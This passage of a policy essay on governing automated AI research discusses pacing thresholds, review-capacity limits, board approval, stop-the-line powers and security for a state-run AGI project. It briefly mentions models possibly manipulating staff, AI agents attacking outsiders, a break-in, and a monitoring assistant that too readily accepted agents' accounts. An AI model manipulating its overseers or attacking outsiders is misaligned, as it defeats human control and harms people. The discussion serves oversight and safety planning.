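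The letter shows that many people who do this work would welcome limits, which matters because a government would need their help to enforce them. It doesn't show that limits would work, and some signatories may support a slowdown only if every company takes part.

IFP's own version of pacing is fairly mild, since AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Officials would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, it would move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to products for customers. Governments and companies would accept this more easily than switching off data centres, but a rival would find it harder to verify, because satellites can show that a data centre has gone dark but not that it has moved from research to serving customers.

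### Limits on AI inside a state-run project

If states don't reach an agreement, a government might still run its own project more safely. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes rules for a US project. Before using AI to automate its research, the project would need a plan that set red lines on how much authority AI systems could have and how much they could speed up the work. A board of technical experts would have to approve the plan, and Congress would give the board legal power to reject it.

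The speed limit exists because people have to keep up with the work. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that if AI made development 30 times as fast, the project could need at least 30 times as many hours of human review. This illustration assumes that each step forward takes as much checking as before. The real number could be lower if most of the extra work were failed experiments that nobody needed to examine, or higher if AI used methods that people found hard to understand.

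The same reasoning gives a rough formula for the fastest pace that people can oversee:

maximum speed-up = reviewers × gain from better tools ÷ reviewers needed at the original speed

If 100 reviewers are enough today, and the project employs 400 and gives them tools that triple their output, they could keep up with at most a 12-fold speed-up. At a 30-fold speed-up, they could check only 40% of the work. The tools would probably be AI systems too, with the weakness that Wijk and colleagues found in their AI assistant, which too readily accepted the agents' view of events.

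Officials would also struggle to enforce a limit on the speed of research, because nobody can yet measure well how much AI speeds it up. A government that capped the speed-up at fivefold might not be able to tell a threefold speed-up from an eightfold one. Limits on the number of AI researchers, or on the computing power they use, would be cruder but much easier to check.

The technical teams would also have to present evidence of a model's safety before training it, after the main training, before using it inside the project, and whenever they gave it new permissions. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

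Any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run immediately, as workers on Toyota's production lines can stop the line. A longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people. The person on duty to carry out these orders would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A foreign agent on the staff might use this power to sabotage the project, but a false alarm would delay the run by only an hour or so unless senior staff agreed to extend the halt.

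If strictly followed, these rules would probably stop the project. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet produce a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and she thinks the project should accept the delay. A government that started the project to win a race might not accept it. It could weaken the rules, replace the board or declare an emergency, so the safeguards would depend on whether Congress and the courts were willing to defend them.

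To reduce that pressure, Hastings-Woodhouse wants a separate office to track rivals' progress, so that the people building AGI can't exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. She compares this to the Manhattan Project, where some scientists later believed that false estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less careful. The office would also plan for crises, including an attempt by people inside the project to seize power.

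### Would a government be safer than a company?

The best argument for government control is security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models. A stolen model that can do AI research would be controlled by someone who might not follow any of the original project's rules.

Government control could also reduce the pressure to be reckless. Companies are reluctant to follow stricter rules than their competitors, and Anthropic's safety policy let it lower its own requirements if a less careful developer was getting ahead. A government that had merged or stopped all private projects could set one safety threshold for the whole country. But it would still be competing with its rival abroad, and a defence ministry may find it harder than a company to accept falling behind.

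One argument against government control is secrecy. Most of what the public knows about AI agents attacking outsiders comes from companies and the independent researchers they give access to. A classified project would probably have kept the same incidents secret, so other laboratories couldn't have learned from them. Companies can be secretive too. According to IFP, neither California's AI safety law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. But journalists, customers and competitors can put pressure on a company in ways they can't on a secret programme.

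Secrecy would also make it harder for people inside to object. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that legal protection for whistleblowers may not cover the internal channels that government staff use to voice disagreement. The law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but someone worried about an unpredictable AI system might not be able to prove that the danger was specific.

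Another danger is concentration of power. Katzke and Futerman think control of an ASI would make a coup far more likely to succeed. They apply this to companies too, but a state already has an army, police and prisons, so controlling an ASI would remove one of the few remaining limits on its leaders.

Governments seem better than companies at preventing theft, but worse at letting outsiders find mistakes. Outside scrutiny seems more important as long as nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably obedient. A government can also provide much of the security without taking over the research. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to place staff inside the leading companies, and wants intelligence agencies to help those companies stop spies. If the state does take over, the project will need independent critics with security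 clearances and the power to stop it.

### What a state can do alone

IFP makes 23 recommendations for the United States, most of which need no agreement with China. It chose measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated research proved less dangerous than feared. Some would work whatever China did, but others would lose much of their value if China refused to cooperate.

| Measure | Value if the rival does nothing |
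| --- | --- |
| Better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics | Nearly all of it remains |
| Protecting model files from theft | All of it remains, and it matters more if the rival is racing |
| Tracking foreign data centres and chips | Most of it remains, though it shows where computing happens better than what it is for |
| Reporting rules and government experts inside companies | Nearly all of it remains |
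| Tighter chip controls and action against copying | Much of it remains, but the rival can retaliate or make more of its own chips |
| Verification technology | Some remains, because domestic companies could use it to check each other |
| Joint risk guidelines | Very little remains |
| Slowing the country's own research | Depends on the size of its lead |

Better defences are the safest choice because they work against hostile states, criminals and runaway AI agents. IFP proposes using leading models to find and repair weaknesses in widely used software before attackers exploit them. It estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, and that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months. Defenders with early access to the best models would therefore have about eight months to prepare for each new level of ability, but attackers would become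 roughly three times as capable in that time. Biological attacks are harder to defend against because they take less time and money than preparing defences such as vaccines.

Some of the most useful measures are cheap. RAND estimates that a small data centre secure enough to protect models from foreign intelligence services would cost $37 million to $50 million, and a full-scale one up to $345 million. IFP wants CAISI to receive at least $84 million a year, about 0.01% of what five large American technology companies were expected to invest in AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026.

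IFP also wants to lengthen the American lead so that the United States can be more careful. It estimates the current advantage in computing power at about tenfold, lower than the 80,000 Hours estimate of sixteenfold, and thinks stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise it to well over a hundredfold. If copying were also reduced, the lead in capability could in the best case exceed two years. This roughly matches the figures used earlier, by which a further tenfold advantage would add about 13 months to the present eight-month lead and the seven months IFP expects to gain from stopping the copying.

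Companies could use a longer lead for safety research, as IFP hopes, or simply to get further ahead. China might also see the controls as proof that it has to race. The lead would make the world safer only if the government decided in advance how to use the extra time, perhaps by setting the thresholds at which automated research must slow down.

China has less room to slow down alone because it has no lead to give up. But it could strengthen its defences, protect unreleased models and limit the authority of AI systems in its own laboratories even if the United States did none of these things.
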